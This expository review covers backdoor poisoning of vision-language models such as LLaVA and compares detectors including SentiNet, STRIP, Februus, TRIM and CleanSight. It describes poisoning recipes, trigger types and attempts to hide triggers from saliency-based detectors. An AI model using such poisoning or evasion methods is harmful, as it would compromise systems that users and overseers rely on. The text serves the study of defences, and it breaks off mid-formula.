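# Backdoor detection without clean reference data, gradients or external modules

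## Backdoor attacks and what a detector can draw on

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model. The model performs as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but gives an output chosen by the attacker when the input contains a trigger, which may be a small pattern, a distortion, an object or a particular wording. In the standard example, from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a classifier of American street signs misread stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever they carried a particular sticker. Its accuracy on clean images dropped by less than 1%, so the usual check on held-out images did not reveal the backdoor. Retraining the network on Swedish signs did not remove it, and accuracy on those signs still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present.

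Backdoor detection means searching a model, its training data or its inputs for signs of a backdoor attack. Many detectors compare the suspect material with something the defender trusts. Defenders often have no such reference, so newer detectors try to use only signals from inside the suspect model.

### Planting a backdoor by poisoning

An attacker who can add or alter training examples needs no access to the model. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, demonstrated this on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model (a language model that also takes images). They fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained the finished model further for one task, on 6,218 samples from ScienceQA, a collection of illustrated science questions with lettered answers. In a tenth of the samples, about 620, they painted a solid black square over the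 centre of the image, one sixteenth as wide as the image's shorter side, and replaced the correct letter with the phrase "Backdoor Attack!". They left the questions alone. Training then followed its normal course and minimised the average error over clean and poisoned samples together:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)\,\sim\, D_{\text{clean}}\cup D_{\text{poison}}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{LM}_\theta(\mathrm{VE}(x),q),\,y\big)$$

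Here $x$ is the image, $q$ the question and $y$ the answer in the training set; $\mathrm{VE}$ is the part of the model that encodes the image, and $\mathrm{LM}_\theta$ is the language model with adjustable weights $\theta$. The formula applies equally to poisoned and clean samples. Only the poisoned images contain the square, so linking the square to the phrase is an easy way to reduce the error on the poisoned tenth of the samples, and it barely raises the error on the rest. After training, the model answered 91.72% of clean test questions correctly and replied "Backdoor Attack!" to 97.32% of test images that contained the square.

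No serious attacker would pick that phrase, because anyone who sorted a file full of single-letter answers would find it at once. The phrase does make successful attacks easy to count, and the detector that Rong and colleagues built checks only the image and the question for poison, rather than the answer.

A poisoning rate of 10% is also high. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) needed only about 50 poisoned samples among some 600,000 to get past a face-recognition system more than 90% of the time. For vision-language models, the rate needed depends heavily on the trigger. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on such models, tested a backdoor that made LLaVA-1.5 refuse to answer. With about 1% of the data poisoned, a small patch never triggered the refusal, a picture blended over the whole image triggered it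 97.3% of the time, and a trigger in the text always did. With 5% poisoned, the patch triggered it 99.3% of the time.

### Kinds of trigger

The black square is a patch trigger, which means it is confined to a small region of the image. The original patch-trigger attack, by Gu and colleagues, overwrites a fixed spot with a fixed pattern. Later papers call this attack BadNet.

A global trigger spreads over the whole image. Blend, the attack of Chen and colleagues, mixes a chosen picture faintly into each poisoned image. SIG, which Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) introduced in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, adds faint stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave from one side of the image to the other. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) shifts the existing pixels along a fixed, smooth field instead of adding a pattern, so the picture warps very slightly. Wang, Yao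 and colleagues (2021) introduced FTrojan in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*. It breaks each block of the image into waves of different frequencies, alters a middle and a high one, and converts the result back into pixels, which leaves tiny changes scattered across the image.

A semantic trigger is a natural object, scene or meaning, such as the rare car colour mentioned in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), so the attacker need not alter the image during the attack. The training images may not need editing either. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) found suitable objects already present in widely used image collections and showed that relabelling alone could turn them into triggers. The trigger can also be in the wording of the question. In *TCAP*, Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) tested the prefix "Hello!" and a particular sentence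 structure with no fixed words.

The name SIG can refer to two different attacks. In the original, Barni and colleagues left every label correct and added stripes only to images of the class they wanted the model to choose. This hides the attack from anyone who checks labels, but it requires poisoning far more images. In their digit experiments, the success rate fell rapidly when they altered less than a fifth of the class's images. Liu and colleagues used the same stripes but also changed the labels, as in the black-square example. Their SIG results therefore apply to the stripe pattern, not to the original attack.

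### Who attacks, and what the defender holds

Fine-tuning services are the main setting for the newer detectors. A customer uploads images, questions and answers, and the provider trains its model on them and runs the result. The provider has little control over where the data came from, and some of it may be crowdsourced. An attacker can therefore add poisoned samples to the data but cannot change the training process. Other work assumes a stronger attacker. Gu and colleagues considered a dishonest firm that trains the network for a user, and *Phantasia* (2026) assumes a malicious provider who releases a compromised model to the public. In these cases the victim can examine the model but not the poisoned data.

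The literature uses "detection" for several tasks, and the defender has quite different material to work with in each. One such task is filtering a training set, which means deciding which samples are poisoned. The defender has the whole set, including the answers, can train a model on it, and can spend hours on the task. If an attack took place, the set contains dozens or hundreds of triggered samples, and a detector can look for a minority that resemble one another.

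Run-time screening checks one input to a model already in use. The defender has the model and that input but not the correct answer, and may never have seen another input with the same trigger. The defender must also decide before anyone acts on the output. SentiNet, an early detector of this kind, looks for triggers with saliency maps (heatmaps of how much each image region contributed to the output). The text filters covered in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) also screen at run time, by deleting suspicious words from a prompt.

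A defender judging a finished model must decide whether it contains a backdoor. They have the weights but often neither the training data nor a single triggered input, so they have to work out what a trigger might look like. Neural Cleanse, as Nguyen and Tran describe it, computes a candidate patch for each output class and flags the model if one class's patch is abnormally small, but a trigger that warps the image has no such patch to recover.

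Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 defences and distinguished three tasks: finding malicious samples, finding backdoored models and removing backdoors. They also sorted defences by stage. Nearly 60% work after training, 33% during it and very few before it. However, the stage is not a reliable sign of which task a defence performs. For example, BYE, a detector by Rong and colleagues, filters a training set by the entropy of the model's own attention, but to measure that entropy it first fine-tunes a model on the whole suspect set, including the poisoned samples. Success at one task also does not carry over to another. A filter that splits thousands of samples into two groups cannot classify a single incoming image unless the defender has kept a cut-off from earlier data.

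### Outside help

Beyond the suspect model and the suspect data, a detector may call on several kinds of help:

- Clean images, which the defender trusts to be free of the trigger. Several run-time defences, according to Nguyen and Tran, paste a suspected trigger onto such images to see whether it changes the output there too.
- A clean model, which never learned the backdoor and shows how an honest one would respond.
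- Gradients, which measure how the output would shift if some internal value changed. They require backpropagation, a pass backwards through the network, and many saliency maps depend on them.
- External modules, meaning any separate tool or network. Examples are a program that proposes image regions worth checking and a diffusion model that redraws the image in the hope of destroying the trigger.
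- Labels for tuning: samples that the defender knows to be poisoned or clean and uses to set a threshold. A default setting can bring this help in unnoticed, if its designers chose it by comparing scores on data they had poisoned themselves.

In this field, clean images and clean models are called clean references. A self-contained detector uses only the suspect model and the suspect data, so it cannot use clean references, external modules or labels of known poison. A gradient-free detector needs only forward passes, which compute an output from an input, during detection. The two properties are independent. A method that compares forward passes on suspect and trusted images is gradient-free but not self-contained, while one that computes saliency maps from the suspect model alone is self-contained but not gradient-free. Rong and colleagues claim that BYE has both properties and contrast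 it with SentiNet, which requires gradient heatmaps, region proposals and clean images. The gradient-free claim covers only the detection step, because the fine-tuning before it uses gradients.

A fine-tuning service might have some of this help. Suppose a customer sends satellite pictures with questions about roads and buildings. The provider probably has no trusted pictures of the same kind with answers attached. Staff could check a few hundred samples by hand, which would work against a trigger such as a black square but hardly at all against a warp designed to go unnoticed by people. Abad and colleagues describe a trusted clean set as a standard assumption in the literature, but they call access to clean training data unrealistic when models are shared among large communities of users.

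The provider has its own model from before the customer's data arrived, and may have good reason to trust it. But it has no version fine-tuned for the same task on clean data, and it would need the clean data to make one. Someone who downloads a finished model from a public repository may not even have the earlier version. Extra models also take computing time, since the defender often has to train them from scratch. An outside network adds more computation and another component to trust, and one built for everyday photographs may work poorly on scanned forms or satellite images.

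Anyone who holds a model's weights can compute gradients, though this takes memory and time. Customers of a closed service don't have the weights and, as Abad and colleagues point out, can use the model only as it is. A gradient-free detector may not help them, because one that uses the model's attention still needs access to the model's internals, which only the provider has.

### Attention in a vision-language model

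A vision-language model typically has a vision encoder that turns the image into a series of vectors, a projection module that converts those vectors into a form the language model accepts, and the language model itself. The converted vectors, called visual tokens, are combined in one sequence with the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the instructions and the question. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 visual tokens, one for each cell of a 24-by-24 grid over the image. If the image is square, the black patch at its centre touches only four of those cells.

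The language model passes the sequence through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes non-negative weights, summing to one, over that token and all the tokens before it. These weights determine how much information the head takes from each position. One head's weights form a table with a row for each token. The row for the first generated token, where the model begins its answer, matters most for detection. In ScienceQA the proper answer is a single letter, so this first step already separates a normal reply from the start of "Backdoor Attack!".

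Both Rong and colleagues and Liu and colleagues read this row, but they condense it differently. Rong and colleagues keep only the weights on the $T$ visual tokens and average them over the $H$ heads of a layer $l$:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_{l,h}, \qquad A_{l,h}\in\mathbb{R}^{1\times T}$$

The result is a coarse map of where in the image that layer's attention falls. Liu and colleagues instead keep the heads separate and sum each head's weights on the instructions, the image and the question. This discards position within the image but preserves the balance among the three. Both methods need one forward pass per sample. A large weight shows that a head took information from a region but does not prove that the information decided the answer.

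### Measures

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output, which was 97.32% in the ScienceQA example. To test a filter, researchers delete the training samples it flags, train the original model again on the rest, and measure ASR on the new model. A low ASR is weak evidence that a defence works unless accuracy on clean inputs is also reported, because a broken model also fails to produce the attacker's output. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of defences at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences report ASR, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, report clean accuracy.

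Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, and recall the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags. Say that a filter flags 600 of the 6,218 ScienceQA samples and that 570 of them are among the 622 poisoned ones. Precision is then 95% and recall about 92%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

comes to about 93%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so a detector cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything; at 10% poisoning that would score 18%.

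F1 does not show whether the poisoned samples that a filter misses are enough to plant the backdoor. When Rong and colleagues removed a random fifth of the ScienceQA data, ASR only fell from 97.32% to 97.12%, because about a tenth of the remaining samples were still poisoned. The hypothetical filter above would leave 52 poisoned samples among 5,618, a little under 1%. Judging by the results in *BackdoorVLM*, that might well be too few for a patch trigger but more than enough for a text trigger, although the benchmark used other data and the threshold may differ for ScienceQA.

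AUROC applies to detectors that give each case a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned case scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. When the job is to judge finished models, each case is a whole model rather than a sample. AUROC requires no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. It also somewhat overstates their practical usefulness, because a defender who has to delete samples must choose a threshold, usually without any labelled examples.

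## Finding triggers with gradient maps, region proposals and clean test images

SentiNet (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) is the run-time detector that Rong and colleagues contrast with BYE. It is designed to protect image classifiers against malicious objects that are localized (they fill a small connected part of the image) and universal (the attacker can reuse them on many different images). Most patch triggers meet both conditions. Such an object has to override whatever else the picture shows, and SentiNet tests for this. It finds the region that contributed most to the model's output, pastes it onto clean images and counts how often the model gives the same output.

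In one test, Chou and colleagues used SentiNet on a road-sign detector that Gu and colleagues had poisoned to mistake a stop sign with a yellow flower on it for a warning sign. SentiNet receives a picture of such a stop sign, and the model labels it a warning sign.

### Region proposals and rival classes

SentiNet first looks for other objects the model might have seen in the picture, using Selective Search, a program that proposes parts of an image likely to contain an object. *Selective Search for Object Recognition* (Uijlings, van de Sande and colleagues, 2013) starts from many small regions of similar pixels, merges the two most similar neighbours, recalculates the similarities, and repeats this until the whole image is one region. Similarity depends on colour and texture, with a preference for merging small regions early and for filling gaps. Every region formed along the way counts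 as a proposal, so the proposals come in all sizes. Because no single rule suits every object (a chameleon matches the surrounding leaves in colour but not in texture), the program runs with several rules and colour spaces and pools the results. It does not use information about object classes. On a standard collection of photographs, the proposals covered 99% of the objects, but this took about 10,000 locations per image.

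The model classifies each proposed region, and SentiNet keeps the most confident predictions that differ from the original one. Chou and colleagues kept two, slightly more than the 1.5 classes they estimate for a typical photograph in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The model should classify a region that shows the red octagon without the flower as "stop sign", which becomes a rival class.

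Without rival classes, the suspect region tends to be too large. In one face-recognition example, the heatmap for the attacker's chosen identity covered both the trigger and the real face. Pasting that whole region onto another portrait would hide the other person, making it unclear what had changed the output.

Gradients reduce the candidate regions to two or three. The method could in principle skip the heatmap and test every proposal, but pasting 10,000 regions onto 100 clean images each would require a million classifications for a single input.

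### Heatmaps from gradients

SentiNet makes its heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed for convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network produces a stack of feature maps. A feature map is a grid whose cells record how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. Grad-CAM takes the maps of the last convolutional layer, gives each a weight for the class in question, and adds them up:

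$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $y^c$ is the network's raw score for class $c$, $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map and $Z$ is the number of cells in it. The gradient $\partial y^c/\partial A_{ij}^k$ measures how much the score would rise if the cell at row $i$ and column $j$ became slightly more active. Averaging this gradient over all cells gives the map's weight $\alpha_k^c$. Suppose one map responds to yellow petals, which raise the score for "warning sign", and another responds to white lettering, which lowers it. The petal map then gets a positive weight and the lettering map a negative one, so the weighted sum of the maps is high only around the flower.

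ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because areas with negative values probably belong to other classes, and without it the heatmap sometimes spread beyond the target object.

The method needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Covering each part of the image in turn and measuring how the score changes gives very similar maps, but takes orders of magnitude more computation, according to Selvaraju and colleagues. The method is faster, but its maps are coarse. In VGG-16, a widely used classifier, the last convolutional maps have 14 by 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide.

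SentiNet turns the Grad-CAM heatmap into a mask by keeping everything above 15% of its maximum value. Selvaraju and colleagues used the same threshold to draw boxes around ordinary objects. Their top prediction was wrong for 56.5% of the ImageNet test images, including the 30.4% where the network misidentified the object. A Grad-CAM mask is therefore a rough outline at best, and a threshold as low as 15% tends to make it too large.

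To correct some of this, SentiNet computes a mask for each rival class and subtracts it from the mask for the original answer. The "stop sign" mask should cover the lettering and the octagon, so subtracting it from the "warning sign" mask should leave mainly the flower. SentiNet also keeps the unsubtracted mask as a candidate, in case the subtraction removes too much.

### The paste test and its control

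A heatmap cannot distinguish a trigger from a legitimate feature, because on a clean stop sign the map is also bright over the sign. SentiNet therefore pastes each candidate region onto a set of clean images, 100 in most of the experiments, and counts how many the model assigns to the same class as the original image. A small piece of an ordinary stop sign seldom changes how the model classifies another image. The yellow flower should make the model classify most of the clean images as warning signs, because the attacker trained it to respond to the flower on any sign.

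The count is misleading when the region is large. A mask that covers half the picture hides much of the original image, so most of the visible content is pasted material. A region without a trigger can then "fool" the model on many images merely by covering the object.

To detect this, SentiNet fills the same mask with random noise, pastes it onto the same clean images, and records the model's average confidence. If confidence stays high, the mask leaves enough of each image visible, and the earlier errors must come from the region's content. If confidence drops, the errors probably came from covering the image. A trigger should therefore cause many errors, while confidence should stay high when noise replaces it. A small harmless region causes few errors, and a large one may cause many, but confidence is low when noise replaces the large region.

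The noise must contain nothing the model has learned to recognize. An attacker who controls training could try to make the network respond to a particular noise pattern, so Chou and colleagues suggest choosing the pattern after training. In their face-recognition test, random noise and a checkerboard gave almost identical results.

To decide which combinations of an input's two numbers are abnormal, SentiNet computes both numbers for clean images, takes the outermost points and fits a curve through them by least squares. A fixed limit for each number would be hard to choose, and fitting a dividing line between clean and triggered inputs would require examples of the attack. Some clean points still fall outside the curve, and SentiNet uses their distance from it to set a tolerance. It classifies any input farther out than that as an attack. SentiNet therefore uses the clean images both as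 surfaces for pasting and to define what is normal. If they differ from the images the model receives in use, the curve may be in the wrong place even when the paste test works.

### What the tests measured

Chou and colleagues tested three networks. The detection rates below count only attacks that changed the model's answer. The control was random noise, except for the video, where it was the checkerboard.

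| Network | Attack | Attacks that worked | Detected | Clean inputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, with weights altered by the attacker | Backdoor: square trigger in the bottom-right corner | 368 of 400 | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Road-sign detector trained on poisoned data | Backdoor: yellow flower below the word "stop" | 134 of 145 | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| ImageNet classifier, uncompromised | Adversarial patch at a random position | 338 of 400 | 98.5% | 95.3% |
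| ImageNet classifier, uncompromised | Two adversarial patches | 369 of 400 | 99.2% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet classifier, uncompromised | Printed adversarial patch beside a banana, on video | 541 of 541 frames | 93.7% | 90.2% |

Only the top two rows concern backdoors. The other rows test adversarial patches, which are patterns computed to exploit weaknesses that an honestly trained network already has, so the model in those rows had no backdoor. The average detection rate of 96.22% that Chou and colleagues report therefore mixes the two kinds of attack. It combines three backdoor results (the face-recognition attack with each of two kinds of noise, and the road signs) with two from digital patch tests.

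The evidence on location is also weaker, because both backdoor triggers sat in a fixed place and only the adversarial patches moved. The results for adversarial patches are still encouraging. When an image contained two patches, SentiNet found both 97.4% of the time, even though the method assumes a single connected region.

The road-sign result is much weaker than the rest. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the coarser heatmaps, which had 12 by 12 cells in this network and 16 by 16 in the face-recognition network. The coarser masks probably included pieces of the sign along with the flower, which blurred both measures. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in task, trigger and type of network, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of heatmap resolution.

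A false-alarm rate of 13.1% would be a serious problem in use. If one road sign in a hundred carried the trigger, then among 1,000 signs SentiNet would catch eight or nine of the ten triggered ones and also flag about 130 clean ones, a precision of roughly 6%. At the face-recognition rates, precision would be about 80%, although that figure rests on a single false alarm in 400 images. In video, a system can reduce false alarms by taking a majority vote over several frames. Chou and colleagues found that voting gave the right answer throughout the clean banana video and still rejected the video with the patch.

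Speed was another limit. Selective Search took 2 seconds per image and Grad-CAM took 0.4. Chou and colleagues report about 2.5 seconds for the whole procedure, but this includes only 0.1 seconds for classifying the pasted images, which is what they expected from an efficient implementation. Their own implementation took about 2.5 seconds for that step, so the whole procedure actually took nearly 5. Neural networks can propose regions in as little as 0.02 seconds, but Chou and colleagues rejected them because earlier work had shown that an attacker can manipulate the position and size of the proposed regions, so adding such a network could open a new way to attack the detector.

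### Where the assumptions fail

An attacker who knows about SentiNet would want a patch that fools the model without appearing on the heatmap. Chou and colleagues tried to make such patches, but the patches fooled the model less often as they became less salient, and only a small minority of attempts achieved both aims. They take this as a sign that Grad-CAM measures something the attack depends on. However, the experiment used adversarial patches on an uncompromised model, whereas a backdoor attacker may control the training and so be able to shape the network as well as the patch.

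SentiNet also has trouble with large triggers. As a patch grows, its noise version covers more of each clean image and the model's confidence falls, so a large trigger begins to resemble a large harmless object. Chou and colleagues found that patches covering more than about 35% of the image could drop below the detection curve while still succeeding 90% of the time. They describe very large objects as a hard case for SentiNet, and note that a large enough picture of a real toaster will also make a classifier output "toaster".

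The method fails more completely on triggers spread over the whole image. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) adapted SentiNet to filter training sets and fixed its false-alarm rate at 5%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it caught all the BadNet samples but only 2.2% of those with Blend and 2.3% of those with WaNet. Flagging samples at random at the same rate would have caught 5%. After the researchers deleted the flagged samples and retrained the model, BadNet's ASR fell from 100% to 0.7%, while Blend's fell only from 93.5% to 90.7%. A cut-out piece of a faint, image-wide pattern probably carries too little of the trigger to affect another picture. The same filter did better against Blend on German traffic signs, but still caught only 42.2% of the samples.

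The perfect BadNet score overstates what SentiNet can do unaided. The researchers gave it the location of each patch trigger, so it relied on Grad-CAM only for the other triggers. The 100% score therefore confirms that pasting exposes a patch once the defender has found it, but does not measure how often the heatmap would have found it.

Even with that help, pasting can fail if the trigger isn't universal. The same study included TaCT, an attack whose trigger works only on images of one chosen class. SentiNet caught all TaCT samples on CIFAR-10 but only 22.1% on the traffic signs, with large differences between runs. The traffic-sign dataset has 43 classes, so a random clean set would contain few images on which the trigger could work.

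### Later defences

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) keeps the heatmap but drops the region proposals and the paste test. It computes a Grad-CAM map for the model's answer, cuts out the most influential region and fills the hole using a generative adversarial network. In this setup, one network learns to fill gaps while others learn to tell its output from real pictures. The model then classifies the repaired picture. Cutting out the region without repairing the picture lowered accuracy by as much as 10%.

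Februus treats every input this way, so it doesn't need a test for whether a region is a trigger. A heatmap that highlights part of a clean image does little harm if the repair is good. Across four tasks with patch triggers, ASR fell from 100% to at most 0.25%, and accuracy on clean images fell by no more than about 1.7 percentage points. The system took at most 30 milliseconds per image, compared with the 23.3 seconds that Doan and colleagues report for SentiNet.

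Doan and colleagues' method still depends on clean data, both to train the repair network and to choose how much of each image to remove. The images for the repair network must be free of the trigger but need no labels, which makes them easier to collect. Setting the removal threshold requires labelled test images. Doan and colleagues removed as much as they could while keeping the loss of accuracy on those images below 2%.

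Large triggers cause a different problem for Februus. When a trigger covered a quarter of a traffic sign, Februus still held ASR to 1.93%, but accuracy fell to 80.6% because too little of the sign remained to guide the repair. Februus was less effective against a face-recognition backdoor that responded only to certain people, reducing ASR from 97.95% to 15.24%. Doan and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the network to keep the trigger off the heatmap. As in the SentiNet experiments, the attack weakened as the network was trained harder to hide the trigger. The network's ordinary accuracy and confidence also fell. This is better evidence about backdoors than the patch experiment because the attacker controlled the training.

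*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) uses no gradients or clean images but relies more heavily on outside networks. Its defence, TRIM, reverses SentiNet's test by painting a candidate region out of the original image and checking whether the model's prediction changes. One network divides the image into regions, and another summarises each region so that TRIM can recognise patterns it has encountered before. A diffusion model does the painting for high-resolution images. If removing a region changes the prediction, TRIM treats the region as suspect and repaints it before the final classification. Removing a real dog's head might also change the prediction, so TRIM ignores regions that cover more than a quarter of the image.

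On CIFAR-10, TRIM lowered average ASR from 97.94% to 3.77%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.89% to 85.83%. The results include an attack called Blended, but the caption gives the trigger size as 3 by 3 pixels, so they are poor evidence of how TRIM handles a picture blended over the whole image. Such a trigger would not fit inside any region that TRIM would remove. Triggers that change with each input were the hardest case, with a remaining ASR of 16.34%.

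The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends using detectors that locate patches as one layer of defense among several. Each input would get a quick search and a light repair, and any suspicious model would get a deeper inspection. This role seems sensible because the detectors' results depend sharply on the trigger.

### Saliency maps as evidence

A heatmap should be able to find a visible patch. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compared a clean and a backdoored network on the same pictures. The backdoored network's Grad-CAM map for the attacker's class concentrated on the trigger, while adding the trigger barely changed the clean network's maps.

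SentiNet's maps were coarse, and finer ones might help. *Explainability Matters* (2021), a study of medical images, applied Grad-CAM to a middle layer and located the trigger more precisely than with the last layer. But Selvaraju and colleagues had found that maps from shallower layers distinguish classes less well, and SentiNet relies on that distinction when it subtracts the maps of rival classes. The medical study also compared clean and triggered versions of the same picture, whereas a defender normally has only one version and doesn't know which it is.

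In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on misleading signals planted in the data, then tested whether explanation methods would reveal this to someone who didn't know what to look for. The methods they tried, including those that score parts of the input as saliency maps do, were ineffective, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Methods that score the input also sometimes pointed to a misleading signal that the model didn't use.

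A backdoor is a misleading signal that someone planted on purpose, so the result is directly relevant to saliency-based detection. For SentiNet, it matters less for false alarms than for misses, because a harmless region should fail the paste test. If the mask leaves out the trigger, SentiNet pastes the wrong region, and no later step can recover the right one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown signals, and proposes a common way to score them because the field has no agreed one. Even then, a defender would have to know which method to trust for a trigger that nobody has seen yet.

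### When the model is a transformer

Grad-CAM's formula assumes that each cell in a grid of feature maps corresponds to a place in the image. Convolutional layers preserve that correspondence because each cell draws on a limited neighbourhood. In transformers, the networks behind current vision-language models, attention heads can move information between distant positions at every layer. A defender can still arrange LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens in their grid and compute gradients for them, but after several layers the token for one corner may hold information from the opposite corner, so a bright cell may not mark the trigger's location. The defender must also choose which layer to use, because there is no last convolutional layer to use by default.

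The score $y^c$ is less of an obstacle, because Selvaraju and colleagues allow it to be any output that has a gradient, including a word in an answer. The score of the first generated token would therefore do. The backward pass then has to go through a language model with billions of weights, which takes far more memory than a backward pass through VGG-16.

SentiNet's other steps suit free-form answers even less. It picks rival classes from a fixed list of labels, which a model that writes sentences doesn't have. The paste test needs clean images with suitable questions, and a rule for when two answers count as the same. On ScienceQA, a harmless region might often appear to fool the model because different questions share the same correct letter. If the trigger is a phrase in the question, no region of the image contains it.

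A transformer's attention weights can be used instead of the heatmap to locate a region, without any gradients. But they can't replace the clean images, because a concentrated patch of attention may be on the part of a diagram that the question asks about rather than on a trigger.

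## Clean images, clean models and outside networks as a standard of comparison

If a detector gives every input a suspicion score, clean images show the defender which scores are normal. For example, the defender can score 1,000 trusted images and set the cut-off at the score that only ten of them exceed. Later clean inputs should then cause false alarms about 1% of the time, as long as they resemble the trusted ones. This method requires no example of the attack, and the defender can judge each input as soon as it arrives.

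The cut-off controls only the false-alarm rate. The share of attacks that go undetected depends on how far triggered inputs fall outside the normal range, and a defender can't measure that from clean images alone. Someone judging a finished model has a similar problem and can use a trusted model as the standard.

### Blending inputs with clean images

SentiNet draws a boundary around clean inputs, but it first has to find the trigger. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a run-time detector that skips this step. It blends the whole input with 100 clean images, one at a time, and classifies each blend. If the input contains a universal trigger, the model should keep predicting the attacker's class whichever clean image is blended in.

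Gao and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits and a backdoor that makes the model classify any digit with a small square in the corner as a 7. The model's predictions varied when they blended a clean 8 with other digits, but after they added the square to the same 8, it predicted 7 for every blend.

STRIP's score is an average entropy:

$$\mathbb{H} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

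Here $N$ is the number of blends, $M$ the number of classes and $y_{n,i}$ the probability that the model assigns to class $i$ for blend $n$. A low score is suspicious. Gao and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how much the predictions vary, but the formula computes the entropy of each blend separately, so it measures how unsure the model is about each one. If the model confidently classified the blends of a clean 8 as 5, 3 and 0, the 8 would score as low as a triggered input. In practice, two overlapping digits are usually ambiguous, which is presumably why the method works.

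To set the cut-off, the defender computes the score for clean inputs, fits a normal curve and picks a percentile. On CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs, the defender caught all 2,000 triggered images in each test, even with the false-alarm rate set at 0.5%. With the square trigger on handwritten digits, the defender missed 1.85% of triggered inputs at a 1% false-alarm setting and 0.75% at 3%.

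The normal curve can give an unusable cut-off when the defender wants very few false alarms. For the digits, clean inputs had a mean entropy score of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074, so a false-alarm rate of 0.05% puts the cut-off below zero. Entropy can't be negative, so the detector would never flag anything. The defender could set the cut-off by counting real clean inputs instead of fitting a curve, but a rate that low would take thousands of them.

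Because STRIP doesn't have to find the trigger, it can also detect some triggers that cover the whole image. Gao and colleagues blended a Hello Kitty picture over entire CIFAR-10 images at 70% transparency, and STRIP separated the triggered images from the clean ones perfectly. But the lowest clean score was 0.0035 and the highest triggered score was 0.0024, so a slightly different set of clean images could easily have closed the gap. For a small trigger on the same dataset, the corresponding scores were 0.029 and less than 0.00000001.

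STRIP is cheap to run. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs and added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6.

STRIP, like SentiNet, has trouble with triggers that work only on certain classes. Gao and colleagues planted a backdoor that worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The scores of triggered inputs were still distributed differently from those of clean inputs, but the defender would have needed triggered examples to choose a useful cut-off.

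Blending can also fail for ordinary triggers. *MISA* (2021) showed models whose clean and triggered scores overlapped so much that a good cut-off might not exist. A blend of two pictures may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model doesn't always respond to the trigger in it. Some triggers in the main part of the image raised the entropy above the clean level, so STRIP would rate those inputs as especially safe. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) tested STRIP on a backdoor built into the structure of the network. In that very small test, STRIP flagged none of 20 triggered images.

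### Attention compared with clean samples

CleanSight also uses a normal range, but it computes its score from the model's attention. Zhang, Yang and colleagues designed it after comparing two ways of disrupting a backdoor in LLaVA (*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, 2026). Distorting the image barely lowered the attack success rate, but evening out the attention over the visual tokens removed the backdoor completely, even with the trigger still in the image.

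In the middle layers of a vision-language model, the image normally receives much less attention than the text. Zhang and colleagues found that a trigger reversed this balance and that the extra attention fell on the tokens covering the trigger. They call the effect attention stealing. CleanSight measures it with a ratio for each attention head:

$$S^{\ell,h} = \frac{\sum_{j\in \text{image}} \alpha_j^{\ell,h}}{\sum_{j\in \text{question}} \alpha_j^{\ell,h}}$$

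Here $\alpha_j^{\ell,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to token $j$ when the model is about to produce the next word. A head that gives 10% of its attention to the image and 40% to the question has a ratio of 0.25. If a trigger changes those shares to 60% and 20%, the ratio rises to 3.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, CleanSight uses layers 10 to 12. An earlier study blocked the connections between image and text tokens layer by layer and found that the image begins to influence the text at about layer 10. Three layers with 32 heads each give 96 ratios per input. Zhang and colleagues keep the ratios separate because averaging over heads made clean and triggered inputs harder to tell apart.

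The defender runs 200 clean samples through the suspect model and records the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each ratio. A new input with ratios $s_k$ then gets the score

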